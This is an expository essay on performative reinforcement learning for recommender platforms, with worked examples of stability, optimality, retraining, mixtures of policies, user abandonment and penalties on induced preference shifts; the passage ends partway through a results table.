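A platform needs a standard for judging policies that change its users, even if it has complete data. Normally the best policy is the one that earns the most reward in the environment, but here each policy produces a different environment. Mandal and colleagues define two standards for this situation, performative stability and performative optimality.

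### Two standards

Let V(π′, π) be the expected total discounted reward from using policy π′ in the environment that deploying π produces. A policy π is performatively stable if V(π, π) is at least as high as V(π′, π) for every alternative π′. This comparison keeps the environment fixed, so it ignores any change the alternative would cause. A policy π is performatively optimal if V(π, π) is at least as high as V(π′, π′) for every π′. Here, each policy is judged in the environment it would produce.

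Mandal and colleagues show the difference with an example that has one state and two actions. The policy takes action a with probability θ and action b otherwise. The reward is 1/2 − εθ for a and 1/2 + εθ for b, where ε is a positive number below 1/4. For instance, a could be a news bulletin and b a comedy. The more news people get, the less they like it and the more they like comedy.

Suppose ε is 0.2 and a quarter of the recommendations are news. News earns 0.45 and comedy 0.55, for an average of 0.525. A policy retrained on this data would show only comedy, because comedy earns more. Without any news, both would earn 0.5, so the average would fall to 0.5, but no other policy would do better in that environment. Showing only comedy is therefore performatively stable, but it earns ε/8 less per step than the performatively optimal policy, which shows a quarter news.

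The platform cannot detect this loss from its data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a platform can test for stability by collecting data under its current policy and checking whether any other policy would do better on that data. It cannot test for optimality this way, because the data generally don't show how another policy would perform once people had responded to it.

### Measuring a policy and its effects

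A stable policy might not exist, and the standard proof that one exists can fail because a blend of two optimal policies may not be optimal. Mandal and colleagues avoid this problem by describing a policy by its occupancy measure, the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later occurrences discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, the occupancies add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. A policy that shows news a quarter of the time and comedy the rest has an occupancy of 2.5 for news and 7.5 for comedy.

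The policy's value is the sum of each occupancy times its reward, here 2.5 × 0.45 + 7.5 × 0.55 = 5.25. Dividing each occupancy by the total for its state gives back the policy. With several states, the occupancies also have to fit the transitions, so the total for each state must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow into it from all states.

Sensitivity limits how strongly the environment responds. If the occupancy measure moves a distance d, the rewards can change by at most ε_r × d and the transition probabilities by at most ε_p × d. In the example, dropping the news changes each occupancy by 2.5 and each reward by 0.05, so ε_r is 0.05/2.5 = 0.02. The transitions never change, so ε_p is zero.

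Mandal and colleagues prove that a stable occupancy measure exists whenever such limits hold. Mandal (2026) writes in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* that these assumptions are hard to verify and that they fail when the response is abrupt, in which case a platform may need a mixture of policies.

### What makes retraining settle

Retraining may fail to reach a stable policy even if one exists. In the example, news and comedy earn the same once the news is gone, so the next retraining could just as well choose all news. To prevent such jumps, Mandal and colleagues subtract from the value a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared occupancies. This regularisation favours policies that spread their choices.

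With this penalty, each retraining in the example changes the share of news from θ to 1/2 − 0.02θ/λ, or to zero if the result is negative. If λ is 0.04 and the platform starts without news, the share goes to 50 per cent, then 25, 37.5 and 31.25, and converges to a third. If λ is 0.01, the share alternates between zero and 50 per cent forever.

Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable solution of the penalised problem if

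λ > 12 × S^1.5 × (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)^4

where S is the number of states. For 10 states, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of 0.01, the right-hand side is 12 × 31.6 × 0.52 / 0.0001, or about 1.97 million. Most of this comes from the discount factor. With a factor of 0.5, the required weight would be about 3,200. If the platform used twice the minimum weight, the theorem would guarantee an occupancy measure within 0.01 of the stable one after 31 retrainings.

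With a penalty this large, what users like has almost no effect on the policy. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the total reward can't exceed 10. With two possible actions in each state, a perfectly even spread of occupancies still has a penalty of nearly 5 million. The policy therefore chooses actions almost entirely to even out the occupancies. The rewards can move its occupancy measure at most about 0.000002 from the most even one the transitions allow, so retraining converges largely because the policy barely responds to the data.

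However, the theorem gives a sufficient weight, and a much smaller one may be enough. In the news and comedy example, the theorem's condition is a λ above 4,800, although any λ above 0.02 works. Mandal and colleagues used a weight of 1 in some of their experiments, in which one agent steers a figure across a grid and others can override its moves. Retraining converged unless the other agents reacted too abruptly. For a given reaction, it converged only if the penalty was heavy enough.

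Mandal and colleagues also give an upper bound on how far the penalised solution can fall short of the best policy for its environment when the penalty is ignored. For the 10-state case, the bound is about 3.5 million times an unspecified constant, so it is uninformative unless that constant is tiny. They expect that a more careful analysis could tighten the bound.

A recommender also needs far more than ten states, because its state may include everything a person has recently watched. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) extends the convergence result to a standard model of large problems, in which rewards and transitions depend on a limited set of features instead of a separate entry for every state.

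### Users who respond gradually

These results assume that the environment adjusts fully before each retraining. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the environment depend on its own previous condition as well as on the policy. If the platform keeps the same policy, the environment gradually approaches a limit. A policy is performatively stable if it is optimal in the limit it produces.

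Suppose a new policy will eventually raise interest in a topic from 0 to 1, and half of the remaining change happens each week. Interest is 0.5 after one week, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. A platform that retrains weekly adapts to users who are still changing. With delayed retraining, the platform might wait three weeks and use only the last week's data, which is closer to the users' eventual response.

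Waiting between retrainings reduces their number but can take longer overall. Consider an example with 10 states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and an environment that carries over 90 per cent of any earlier difference from one round to the next. Under Rank and colleagues' theorems, getting within 0.01 of the stable occupancy measure requires 157 retrainings without waiting and 8 with it. But if the environment can change by at most 1 in a round, and its sensitivity to the policy is 0.1, the platform has to wait 66 rounds each time, or 528 in total. Delayed retraining can, however, use a lighter penalty when the policy has only a weak immediate effect.

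Delayed retraining also wastes data from the earlier weeks. Rank and colleagues propose Mixed Delayed Repeated Retraining (MDRR), which pools data from all the weeks but takes more from recent ones. If each week supplies 1.1 times as much as the week before, three successive weeks supply 30, 33 and 37 per cent of the total. A platform that can collect 1,000 records a week could then train on about 2,700 records instead of 1,000.

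Including older records makes the estimate less noisy but also out of date. In the example, the pooled average interest is 0.72, compared with 0.875 in the last week. If only 5 per cent of the remaining change happened each week, the two figures would be 0.10 and 0.14. Pooling therefore distorts the estimate less when users change slowly. But both figures are then far below the eventual value of 1, so the platform also has to keep each policy in place for longer.

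In grid experiments with 20 runs per method, MDRR settled faster than the other two methods, whether the second agent moved 50 or 15 per cent of the way to its new response each round. Rank and colleagues measured how far each policy was from the average of the last ten policies in its run, so the results show how quickly a method settles but not how good its final policy is.

### Searching for the optimal policy

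*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) uses a model to prove that a stable policy can be the worst one available. We can read the model as a platform deciding how strongly to promote documentaries, on a scale from 0 to 1. Promotion at level θ raises interest to 0.8θ. The platform's gain is the level of promotion times interest, minus a penalty of θ²/2.

Full promotion produces an interest of 0.8 and a gain of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Retraining treats interest as fixed at 0.8, so the best level of promotion appears to be 0.8, with a predicted gain of 0.32. But when the platform cuts promotion to 0.8, interest falls to 0.64 and the gain is only 0.19. The next retraining cuts promotion to 0.64. Each cut is an improvement according to the latest data, but repeated cuts shrink promotion towards zero, which is the only stable level and earns nothing, less than any other level.

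Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal solutions must lie close together under certain conditions, including a limit on how quickly the loss changes with the data. Miller and colleagues point out that this guarantee can be too loose to tell us anything. In the documentary example, it puts the two solutions at most 1.6 apart, but the scale is only 1 long, so they could never be that far apart anyway.

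Retraining misses such losses because it accounts for only part of the gap between the current policy and the optimal one. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) splits this gap into what the optimal policy would gain in the current environment and what it would gain from the environment changing in response to it. For the policy that shows only comedy, the first part is zero because everything earns 0.5 in its environment. The whole shortfall of 0.025 per step comes from how users' reactions would change if the policy showed some news.

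To find the optimal policy, an algorithm has to learn how the environment changes in response to the policy. Basu and colleagues' method adjusts the policy in the direction that raises its value fastest. Calculating that direction requires an estimate of how rewards and transitions respond to the policy. In a grid simulation, their method reached a value of about 18, while a method designed to find a stable policy stayed near zero.

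The theoretical guarantee is weaker than this result suggests. Even in the best case analysed, it allows a remaining gap as large as the biggest possible reward divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the gap could be 10, which is half the distance between the worst and best possible totals.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, optimise a policy without modelling how the environment responds to it. Their algorithm tries a small random change to the policy and the opposite change, measures the value of each version in the environment it produces, and repeats this many times to find which direction of change improves the policy. They prove that it can get as close as desired to the optimum of a regularised problem, provided the regularisation is strong enough compared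 with the environment's response. But halving the permitted error requires about 16 times as many measurements.

The settings for the simulation, which has five states and four actions, imply about 800,000 measurements. On a real platform, each measurement would require deploying a policy and waiting for users to respond, so this approach is practical only with a good simulator or far fewer measurements.

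In that simulation, the reward for an action equals the probability that the policy takes it. A policy that chooses evenly among the four actions earns 0.25 per step whichever it picks, so it is performatively stable, and retraining doesn't change it. Chen and Huang's algorithm moves away from this policy and earns more. If the four actions were four kinds of content, the higher reward would come from showing some kinds less often, which might be bad for the people who liked them.

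### A policy that meets both standards and loses half its users

A policy can be stable and optimal and still exclude a group, as the following constructed example shows. A platform has two items, A and B, and cannot tell its users apart. Its policy shows A with probability x and B otherwise. Group A likes only item A, and group B likes only item B. People stay if the platform suits them, so group A's share of the users becomes x. The reward is the probability that a user gets an item they like.

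If the current policy is x, a new policy y would earn

x × y + (1 − x) × (1 − y)

in the present environment. Always showing A makes x equal to 1, and the formula reduces to y, which is highest at 1. The policy is therefore performatively stable. It is also performatively optimal, because every remaining user gets what they like and the reward can't exceed 1. Group B has gone. Always showing B has the same properties with the groups reversed.

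At the even split, x is 0.5 and the formula gives a reward of 0.5 for every y. No alternative would do better in this environment, so the even split is also performatively stable. It keeps both groups, but its reward is the lowest any policy can get in its own environment, which makes it the worst policy once the effect on users is counted.

The increase from 0.5 to 1 comes entirely from the change in which users are present. For a population that stays half A and half B, every policy earns 0.5. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, the gain from moving from the even split to item A is due to steering, not learning. An algorithm that searches for the performatively optimal policy will make this move by design, while one that retrains may end up there without being designed to.

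The example also assumes that group B would return if the platform showed B again. Retraining still never brings the group back, because a platform that always shows A collects no data from people who want B. In practice, some of those people would have found another service, which makes the loss harder to undo.

A policy that could distinguish the groups would give each its own item and earn a reward of 1 without losing anyone. The conflict arises because the platform has to treat everyone alike, as it may have to with newcomers. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) finds more generally that performatively stable solutions can produce severe polarisation and large differences in loss between groups. Common fairness mechanisms can reduce the unfairness, but they may fail or disrupt the stability. Keeping group B requires a condition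 that is not in the reward, such as a minimum retention level for each group.

### Two meanings of stability

Performative stability means that a policy is optimal for the data it produces. Dynamic stability means that the system returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance, as in Dean and colleagues' model of rival services.

The even split is performatively stable but not dynamically stable. Suppose chance raises group A's share to 51 per cent. Item A now suits slightly more people, so a platform that fully retrains shows only A from then on. If each retraining instead raises x, the probability of showing A, by a tenth of the difference between the two groups' shares, the difference grows by 20 per cent each time. x reaches 56 per cent after 10 retrainings, 88 per cent after 20 and 100 per cent after 22.

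The policy of always showing A survives the same kind of disturbance. If the platform shows B to 2 per cent of users as an experiment, group B returns and makes up 2 per cent of the population. Item A still suits the other 98 per cent, so the next retraining goes back to showing A to everyone.

| Policy | Performatively stable | Performatively optimal | Dynamically stable | Who remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
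| Always A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Group A |
| Even split | Yes | No | No | Both groups |
| Always B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Group B |

Dynamic stability depends on how the platform retrains as well as on how users respond. In the news and comedy example with a λ of 0.01, showing one sixth news is a stable solution of the penalised problem, but full retraining overshoots it and ends up alternating between no news and half news. If each retraining moves only a third of the way to the new optimum, the share of news settles at one sixth. For the even split between A and B, smaller steps only delay the move away from it, because each retraining pushes further in the direction of the disturbance.

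Whether retraining leads back to a stable policy also depends on how strongly users respond. In Miller and colleagues' model, each retraining multiplies the level of promotion by 0.8, so the platform always returns to promoting nothing. If interest rose to 1.2θ instead, each retraining would multiply the level of promotion by 1.2. Promoting nothing would still be performatively stable, but any promotion, however small, would grow to the maximum.

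Regularisation can make the even split dynamically stable. With Mandal and colleagues' penalty and a discount factor of 0.9, each retraining divides a small deviation from the even split by 10λ, so the deviation doubles when λ is 0.05 and halves when λ is 0.2. The larger penalty keeps group B, but only because it discourages the platform from favouring either item. On a platform with a hundred kinds of content, each liked by a different group, a very heavy penalty would keep every group but give each person something they like only about 1 per cent of the time.

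### The same example as one person's taste

The example can also describe a single person. Let A be comedy and B drama, and let x be the share of comedy in the person's recommendations. The person's taste adapts, instead of people leaving, so on a given evening they want comedy with probability x and drama otherwise. The reward formula stays the same.

Someone who gets equal amounts of comedy and drama is in the mood for half of what the system shows. If comedy does slightly better one week, retraining makes the system show more of it, and the person wants it more often. Eventually, they get only comedy and always want it. This comedy-only policy is performatively stable, performatively optimal and dynamically stable, and the person's satisfaction has doubled, but they have lost their taste for drama.

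Recognising each user would have saved group B, but it does not prevent this narrowing. Suppose the system learns a separate policy for each person, and one person starts with a 51 per cent chance of wanting comedy and another with a 49 per cent chance. Retraining moves the first to comedy alone and the second to drama alone. People with nearly balanced tastes would split into two opposite groups, and each person's policy would be optimal for the taste it had produced.

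## Stability when users respond abruptly

Mandal and colleagues' guarantees for retraining assume that a small change in the policy changes the environment only a little. This assumption can fail when users tolerate a service up to some limit and then quit.

*Learning with Abandonment* (Johari and Schmit, 2018) models users who respond abruptly. For example, a platform decides how many emails to send, and each user has a hidden limit. More emails bring more reward until they exceed the limit, and then the user unsubscribes for good.

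If the limits vary enough, the population still responds smoothly. Suppose 1,000 users have limits evenly spread between 0 and 10 emails a week. Raising the average from 4.9 to 5.1 emails a week drives away another 20 people. If all 1,000 have a limit of 5, the same change drives everyone away. Any rise across that limit, however small, would have the same effect, so the population's sensitivity is unbounded.

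Users can also leave as a group because each departure gives others a reason to go. In Kiyohara and colleagues' example with one group of viewers and one of creators, both groups collapse if they start slightly below half size and flourish if they start slightly above it. Two nearly identical policies could therefore lead to very different environments.

### When no single policy is stable

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) illustrates the problem with a case where the policy is a single number, which we can read as the share of news in a feed. If more than half of the feed is news, users want none, and if half or less is news, they want only news. The loss is the squared difference between the share they get and the share they want.

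No share of news is stable here. Retraining on data from any share up to a half leads to all news, and retraining on data from any higher share leads to no news, so the platform alternates between the two forever. The lowest possible loss is 0.25, at exactly half news, but users then want only news, so retraining moves the platform away from that share too.

A smoother response restores a stable policy, but retraining may still not reach it. Suppose the share of news users want falls steadily from 100 to 0 per cent as the share they get rises from 45 to 55 per cent. Showing 50 per cent news is now stable, because users who get 50 per cent want 50 per cent. But users who get 51 per cent want 40, and users who get 40 want 100, so retraining soon returns to the extremes. The platform could approach the stable share by trial and error when it has only one number to set, but this is much harder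 for a policy with thousands of parameters.

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves how hard this search can be. The result depends on ρ, a measure of how strongly the data respond to the policy compared with how sharply the loss curves. In the news example, ρ is how many percentage points the wanted share moves for each point of news, which is 10 in the smoother version. Retraining converges if ρ is below 1. When ρ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable policy is "PPAD-hard", meaning it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. This is a worst-case result, so a particular platform's problem may be easier.

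### Drawing the policy at random

Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by letting the platform use a mixture of policies. The platform draws a policy at random, and users respond to the policy it draws. Let L(θ′, θ) be the expected loss of policy θ′ on the data that deploying θ produces. A mixture is performatively stable if, for every fixed alternative θ′,

average of L(θ, θ) ≤ average of L(θ′, θ)

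where both averages are over the random draw of θ.

In the original news example, the platform could toss a coin to choose between showing 50 and 51 per cent news. Users then want only news half the time and no news the other half, and the average loss is about 0.255. The best fixed share for the combined data is 50 per cent, which has a loss of 0.25, so the mixture is within about 0.005 of stability. Replacing 51 with 50.1 brings it closer.

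A platform can find such a mixture with a "no-regret" algorithm. Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed policy in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm's average regret per round shrinks towards zero, even if an opponent chooses each round's data after seeing the policy. Users who react to the policy can't be worse than such an opponent, so the method needs no assumption about how they react. Farina and Perdomo prove that if the platform runs the algorithm for T rounds and then draws at random from the T policies it deployed, the mixture is stable to within the average regret. The same proof covers several platforms that share users, if each runs such an algorithm.

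Retraining qualifies if it uses all the data so far, rather than only the latest, and the loss curves sharply enough. If the example starts with no news, the news shares are then 0, 100, 50, 67, 50, 60, 50 and 57 per cent, and the swings keep shrinking. The theorem guarantees a gap of at most (ln T + 1)/T after T rounds, which is 0.056 after 100 rounds and 0.008 after 1,000. By contrast, an equal mixture of the two policies that ordinary retraining alternates between has a loss of 1, compared with 0.25 for a fixed 50 per cent share.

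These guarantees require a convex loss, which roughly means that the loss has a single valley. The training losses of neural networks are generally not convex. A later paper by the same researchers gives a non-convex example in which every mixture falls short of stability by at least 0.25.

### What stability on average means for one user

A stable mixture guarantees nothing for any particular user. Farina and Perdomo's comparison averages over all users and all draws, but each user experiences one draw at a time.

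The earlier platform, which can't distinguish fans of item A from fans of item B, could toss a coin to decide whether to always show A or always show B. Either way, one group leaves and the other gets what it likes, so the reward is 1. Any fixed policy would earn an average of 0.5 across the two resulting environments. The mixture is therefore stable by a wide margin, even though it always drives one group away.

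This calculation assumes that the group returns when the draw changes. Farina and Perdomo also cover environments that depend on all past policies, with music platforms as their example. For these environments, they guarantee only that no fixed policy would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data that actually arose. If a group leaves for good in round 10 of 1,000, the last 990 rounds contain no data from it, so a policy that offers the group nothing can still meet the guarantee.

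It also matters whether the platform draws one policy for everybody or a separate one for each user, because Mandal assumes that the environment responds to the policy drawn and not to the mixture. With separate draws, this assumption may be reasonable for viewers but not for creators, whose audience reflects all the draws together. A single draw fits the assumption better, but it changes every user's feed at once.

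### Fewer deployments

Finding a mixture of policies can require many trials on users. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, September 2026) presents an algorithm that needs fewer. The algorithm deploys a policy and uses the resulting data to estimate which direction of change would lower the loss. It then discards the part of the parameter space that lies in the opposite direction and picks the next policy from what remains. When the remaining region is small enough, the algorithm calculates the probability with which the mixture should draw each policy tried so far, without further deployments.

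Ignoring constants and smaller factors, this takes d × ln(1/ε) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and ε is the permitted gap. Suppose a platform sets fifteen weights, as in X's feed formula, and the loss is convex in those weights. For a gap of 0.001, d × ln(1/ε) is 15 × 6.9, or about 104 deployments. A general no-regret method needs on the order of 1/ε², or a million. Farina and Perdomo also prove that for gaps this small, no algorithm can do much better than d × ln(1/ε) in the worst case.

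Even 104 deployments may be too many. A large social media platform might manage only a few dozen a year, so the search would take years. For a recommender with a million parameters, the formula gives about 7 million deployments.

The platform can sometimes replace the mixture with a single policy by averaging the parameters of the mixture's policies. Farina and Perdomo prove that this average is stable to the same accuracy as the mixture if ρ is at most 1 and the loss has enough curvature. The mixture must also meet a slightly stricter version of stability, which their algorithm ensures.

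Averaging fails when users respond abruptly. In the news example, the average of 50 and 51 per cent is 50.5 per cent. Users want no news at that level, so the gap jumps from 0.005 to 0.255. The platform therefore has to keep drawing at random in this example instead of using the average.

### Why sequences of recommendations are harder

So far in this section, the policy has affected the data but not a sequence of states. In reinforcement learning, it also affects each user's next state. Mandal shows that two kinds of stability, which he calls local and global, then differ.

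A mixture is globally stable if no fixed policy would have a higher value on average in the environments the mixture produces. Local stability considers each state separately and assumes that the platform follows its current policy afterwards. It also gives each state a weight equal to the share of discounted time that users spend there under the current policy. The local gap is

1/(1 − γ) × the highest average, over π′, of Σₛ d_π(s) × Σₐ (π′(a|s) − π(a|s)) × Q_π(s, a)

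Here π is the policy drawn, d_π(s) is the weight of state s, and Q_π(s, a) is the expected total reward from showing item a in state s and then following π. The global gap uses the same formula but weights each state by how often π′ would reach it.

The difference matters when a good sequence starts with an unpromising step. Suppose a comedy gives a reward of 0.3 and ends the session, while a documentary gives no reward but leads to a second recommendation, where a sequel would give 0.9 and a random video 0.2. The current policy shows the comedy, and would follow a documentary with a random video. With γ = 0.9, changing only the first step gives 0.18, less than the current 0.3. Changing only the second step has no effect, because no user reaches it. The policy is therefore locally stable, even though changing both steps would give 0.81.

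Mandal reaches local stability with a no-regret algorithm called Hedge, which he runs separately in each state. All items start with equal probability. After each deployment, the platform updates them by the rule

πₜ₊₁(a|s) ∝ πₜ(a|s) × exp(η × wₜ(s) × Qₜ(s, a))

and rescales them to add up to one. η sets the step size, and wₜ(s) is the state's weight under the latest policy. Suppose two items are equally likely, with values of 6 and 5, and η is 0.5. In a state with a weight of 20 per cent, the better item's probability rises to 52.5 per cent. In a state with a weight of 1 per cent, it rises only to 50.1.

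However abruptly users respond, drawing at random from all T deployed policies gives a local gap of at most √(S ln A / 2T) / (1 − γ)², where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. But with 10 states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the highest possible value is 10, and guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 takes about 35,000 deployments.

### An example with no globally stable mixture

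Mandal's "survival chain" shows that global stability can be impossible even with a mixture. In a recommender version, a new user makes ten visits, and the platform shows either a comedy or a drama on each. One genre is safe, and the other makes 20 per cent of users quit for good. Users who remain after ten visits bring a reward of 1 per step from then on. The safe genre depends on the deployed policy and is always the one that leaves that policy with fewer users.

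No policy can keep more than 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of users in its own environment. In an equal mixture of two policies, one leaning very slightly towards comedy and the other towards drama, each genre keeps 90 per cent of users per visit, averaged over the two environments. Changing what the platform shows on any one visit therefore gains almost nothing, and the local gap approaches zero as the lean shrinks.

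Changing all ten visits together gives a different result. Always showing comedy keeps all users in one environment and 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent, in the other, an average of about 55 per cent. If a different mixture makes one environment more common, always showing that environment's safe genre does even better. Every mixture therefore falls short of some fixed policy by at least 20 percentage points. With γ = 0.9, this gap is about 0.71, compared with 3.49 for keeping every user.

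If a platform acted on this comparison and deployed the comedy policy, comedy would become the risky genre and only 11 per cent of users would stay. The comparison leaves out this effect, as performative stability always does. The example is extreme, because even the slightest preference for one genre makes the whole environment unfavourable to it. Real users may tire of what a platform favours, but probably not so completely.

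### A guarantee that allows almost any gap

Mandal recovers a form of global stability by requiring the transition probabilities under every policy to stay within ε_P of a single reference set. The distance is the sum of the differences in probability across all possible next states. Within this limit, the transition probabilities can change however abruptly, and no such limit applies to the rewards.

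Under this condition, Hedge without the weights wₜ(s) brings the global gap down to at most

γ × ε_P / (1 − γ)³

plus a term that shrinks with more deployments. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a transition range of 0.01, the remaining gap can be as large as 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.001 = 9. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible value is 10, so the guarantee says very little. When the platform has to estimate values from samples, the permitted gap is three times as large and exceeds the maximum. With a discount factor of 0.5, the original formula gives only 0.04 against a maximum of 2, so the problem lies mainly in planning far ahead.

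A range of 0.01 is also very narrow. If users can only stay or quit, it lets the chance of quitting move by half a percentage point either side of the reference. A change from certainly staying to certainly quitting requires a range of at least 1, for which the formula gives 900. The bound is therefore useless for the abrupt departures that make mixtures necessary.

Mandal also proves a lower bound, using a platform with K items, one of which is special. The special item does slightly better than the others if the platform shows it less than half the time, and slightly worse otherwise. If K is at least 20 and the platform has observed no more than K/(24ε_P²) user histories, then for some choice of the special item the expected gap is at least γε_P/(8(1 − γ)). With the same figures as before and 20 items, this lower bound is about 0.011 for a platform with at most 8,333 histories.

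This theorem shows only that the remaining gap is unavoidable with limited data, though Mandal calls it unavoidable. Once the platform has identified the special item, it can bring the gap close to zero by tossing a coin to decide whether to show the item exactly half the time or slightly less. The survival chain does give a permanent gap, but with a transition range of 0.01 and the same discount factor, that gap is only about 0.005 even for the worst length of chain. The theory permits a gap of up to 9 and does little to show where between these two values the largest possible gap lies.

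### The cost of learning from people who can leave

The global method requires an estimate of every item's value in every state. Mandal assumes that the platform can start a user in any chosen state, show any item and record what follows. This is easy in a simulator, but a real platform can't choose to start a user in the state of having watched ten disappointing films. The local method requires data only for states that users actually reach, but it still has to try every item in those states, including the items most likely to make users leave.

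Such trials can drive away the users they are meant to measure. If each trial makes 5 per cent of the remaining users quit, only 36 per cent are left after twenty. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (2022) builds this risk into the learning problem, since users who leave provide no further rewards or data. In the model of *Sequential Choice Bandits with Feedback for Personalizing users' experience* (2021), the platform also gains no reliable information about the personal limit of a user who has left.

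Johari and Schmit prove that if each user has a fixed limit and the platform knows how limits vary across the population, it should not search for each user's limit. Suppose it plans to send a user two emails a week and later five. Someone with a limit below two leaves either way. For everyone else, five is by assumption the better number, so the platform might as well send five from the start. If it doesn't know how limits vary, it can learn from one user after another, so the earliest users bear most of the harm.

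The best policy in this model can exclude many people. If users' limits are evenly spread between 0 and 10 and each email is worth the same, sending x emails earns x × (1 − x/10) per original user. This is highest at five emails, which makes half of the users unsubscribe immediately. The remaining users are more tolerant, so their later behaviour is weak evidence of what would have kept the others.

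The same selection affects states that users rarely reach. A platform may have little data on tenth visits by people with niche tastes because most of them quit after the third, and those who reach the tenth may be unusually patient. Showing random items to the remaining users can't fill this gap once the others have gone. The platform has to collect the data before these users leave, or win some of them back.

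## Criteria that limit changes in preferences

Performative stability and performative optimality both allow a policy to narrow people's tastes. In the example of comedy and drama, the policy that met both standards left a person wanting only comedy. To prevent this, a platform has to add a limit on changes in taste to the policy's objective and decide which changes to limit.

### Holding a taste still

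Dean and Morgenstern propose rewarding a policy for keeping users' tastes as they were, a goal they call stationary preferences. The reward at step t is the inner product of the user's initial and current preference vectors, p₀ · pₜ, which equals 1 if the user's taste has not changed.

Always showing the nearest item fails this test unless that item matches the user's taste exactly. Suppose a user likes comedy and politics equally, and the catalogue has two programmes, a comedy with some politics and a political show with some jokes. Each is 30 degrees from the user's taste, on opposite sides. With biased assimilation and a step size of 0.1, showing only the comedy moves the user about 17 degrees towards it in ten showings and eventually the full 30. The reward is then cos 30°, or 0.87, so the policy loses 0.13 with every further recommendation.

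Strictly alternating the two programmes keeps the user within 2.3 degrees of the starting point, because the comedy moves the user 2.3 degrees one way and the political show then moves them 2.4 degrees back. Dean and Morgenstern instead draw each recommendation at random. In this example, choosing by a fair coin typically moves the user about 7 degrees from the start, but the average loss is still below 0.01 per recommendation.

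The user keeps coming back because an item's sideways pull is strongest at a distance of 45 degrees. A user who drifts towards the comedy moves away from the political show, so the show's pull strengthens while the comedy's weakens. If both programmes were 60 degrees away, drifting towards one would strengthen its pull, and the same coin tosses would leave the user liking one programme and disliking the other.

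For a larger catalogue, let αᵢ be the probability of showing item i. The average effect of the recommendations depends on the matrix

Σ = α₁q₁q₁ᵀ + α₂q₂q₂ᵀ + …

and the user's taste tends towards the direction that this matrix stretches most, its leading eigenvector. The platform therefore looks for probabilities that make the initial taste that direction. If the comedy is 20 degrees away and the political show 40 degrees away on the other side, it should show the comedy 61 per cent of the time. A policy retrained only on affinity would abandon this mix, because the user's affinity is 0.94 for the comedy and 0.77 for the political show.

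### What the catalogue and the proof require

The method works only if the user's initial taste lies between available items. Specifically, the taste must be a sum of item vectors with positive weights, with the vectors of disliked items reversed. No item's weight may be too large compared with the strength of the user's reaction to it. With two liked items, this means the items must be less than 90 degrees apart. If someone's taste is more political than anything in the catalogue, no mix of the two programmes can keep it from changing.

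With a suitable catalogue, Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total loss over T recommendations is, with high probability, at most

4e² × (s + 2) × (1 + ln((T + s)/s)) + T × ‖v − p₀‖

where v is the taste that the mix leads to. If the platform knows the initial taste exactly and can make v equal to it, the last term vanishes and the bound grows only logarithmically. Otherwise, the error adds a fixed amount to the bound with every recommendation.

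The proof assumes that users become harder to influence over time, with a step size of η/(t + s) at step t. With a constant step size, the user's taste never settles. The items in the mix must also be within 90 degrees of one another and of the user's initial taste.

The proof's conditions on η and s are strict. For the two programmes 30 degrees from the user, η must be at least 16. If a constant in the proof takes its largest allowed value, s must be about 160 million to cover 1,000 recommendations with 95 per cent confidence. Each showing would then move the user by less than a hundred-thousandth of a degree, so there would be almost no change in preferences to prevent. The bound would be lower than the largest possible loss only after tens of billions of recommendations. Dean and Morgenstern note that some of the conditions could be relaxed. For now, the geometry is a better reason than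 the bound to expect the method to work.

Showing varied content to everyone could also affect creators. In Lin and colleagues' model, doing so gave creators overlapping audiences and made polarisation worse.

### Predicting a policy's effect before deployment

Dean and Morgenstern's method needs a known rule for how tastes change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, instead learn the changes from past data. They use a neural network to estimate a user's current tastes from what a system showed the user and what the user chose. They assume a rule linking tastes to choices, and train the network until the choices it predicts match the recorded ones.

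To test a new policy, the researchers let it make recommendations to this model of users. The model makes a choice, which is added to the history, and the cycle repeats. This forecasts how people's tastes would develop under the policy before any real user has encountered it.

The method then compares the forecast with changes that the researchers regard as safe. They use two baselines: the user's initial tastes, and the tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations. The policy's objective is

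r(current tastes) + ν₁ × r(initial tastes) + ν₂ × r(tastes under random recommendations)

where r is the value of the chosen items judged by the tastes in brackets, and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. Suppose a diet of conspiracy videos is worth 0.9 to the person who now watches them, but would have been worth 0.1 to that person at the start and 0.2 after random recommendations. With equal weights, its total is 1.2. A varied diet worth 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 has a total of 1.7, so the policy prefers it.

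Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who gradually adopt tastes that are easier to satisfy. They trained the network on 7,500 ten-step histories. They also made users with certain tastes more predictable, so that a system could gain by moving users towards those tastes. The table shows the total value over a run for policies trained directly on the simulated users.

| Policy | Judged by current tastes | Judged by initial tastes | Judged by tastes under random recommendations |
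|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
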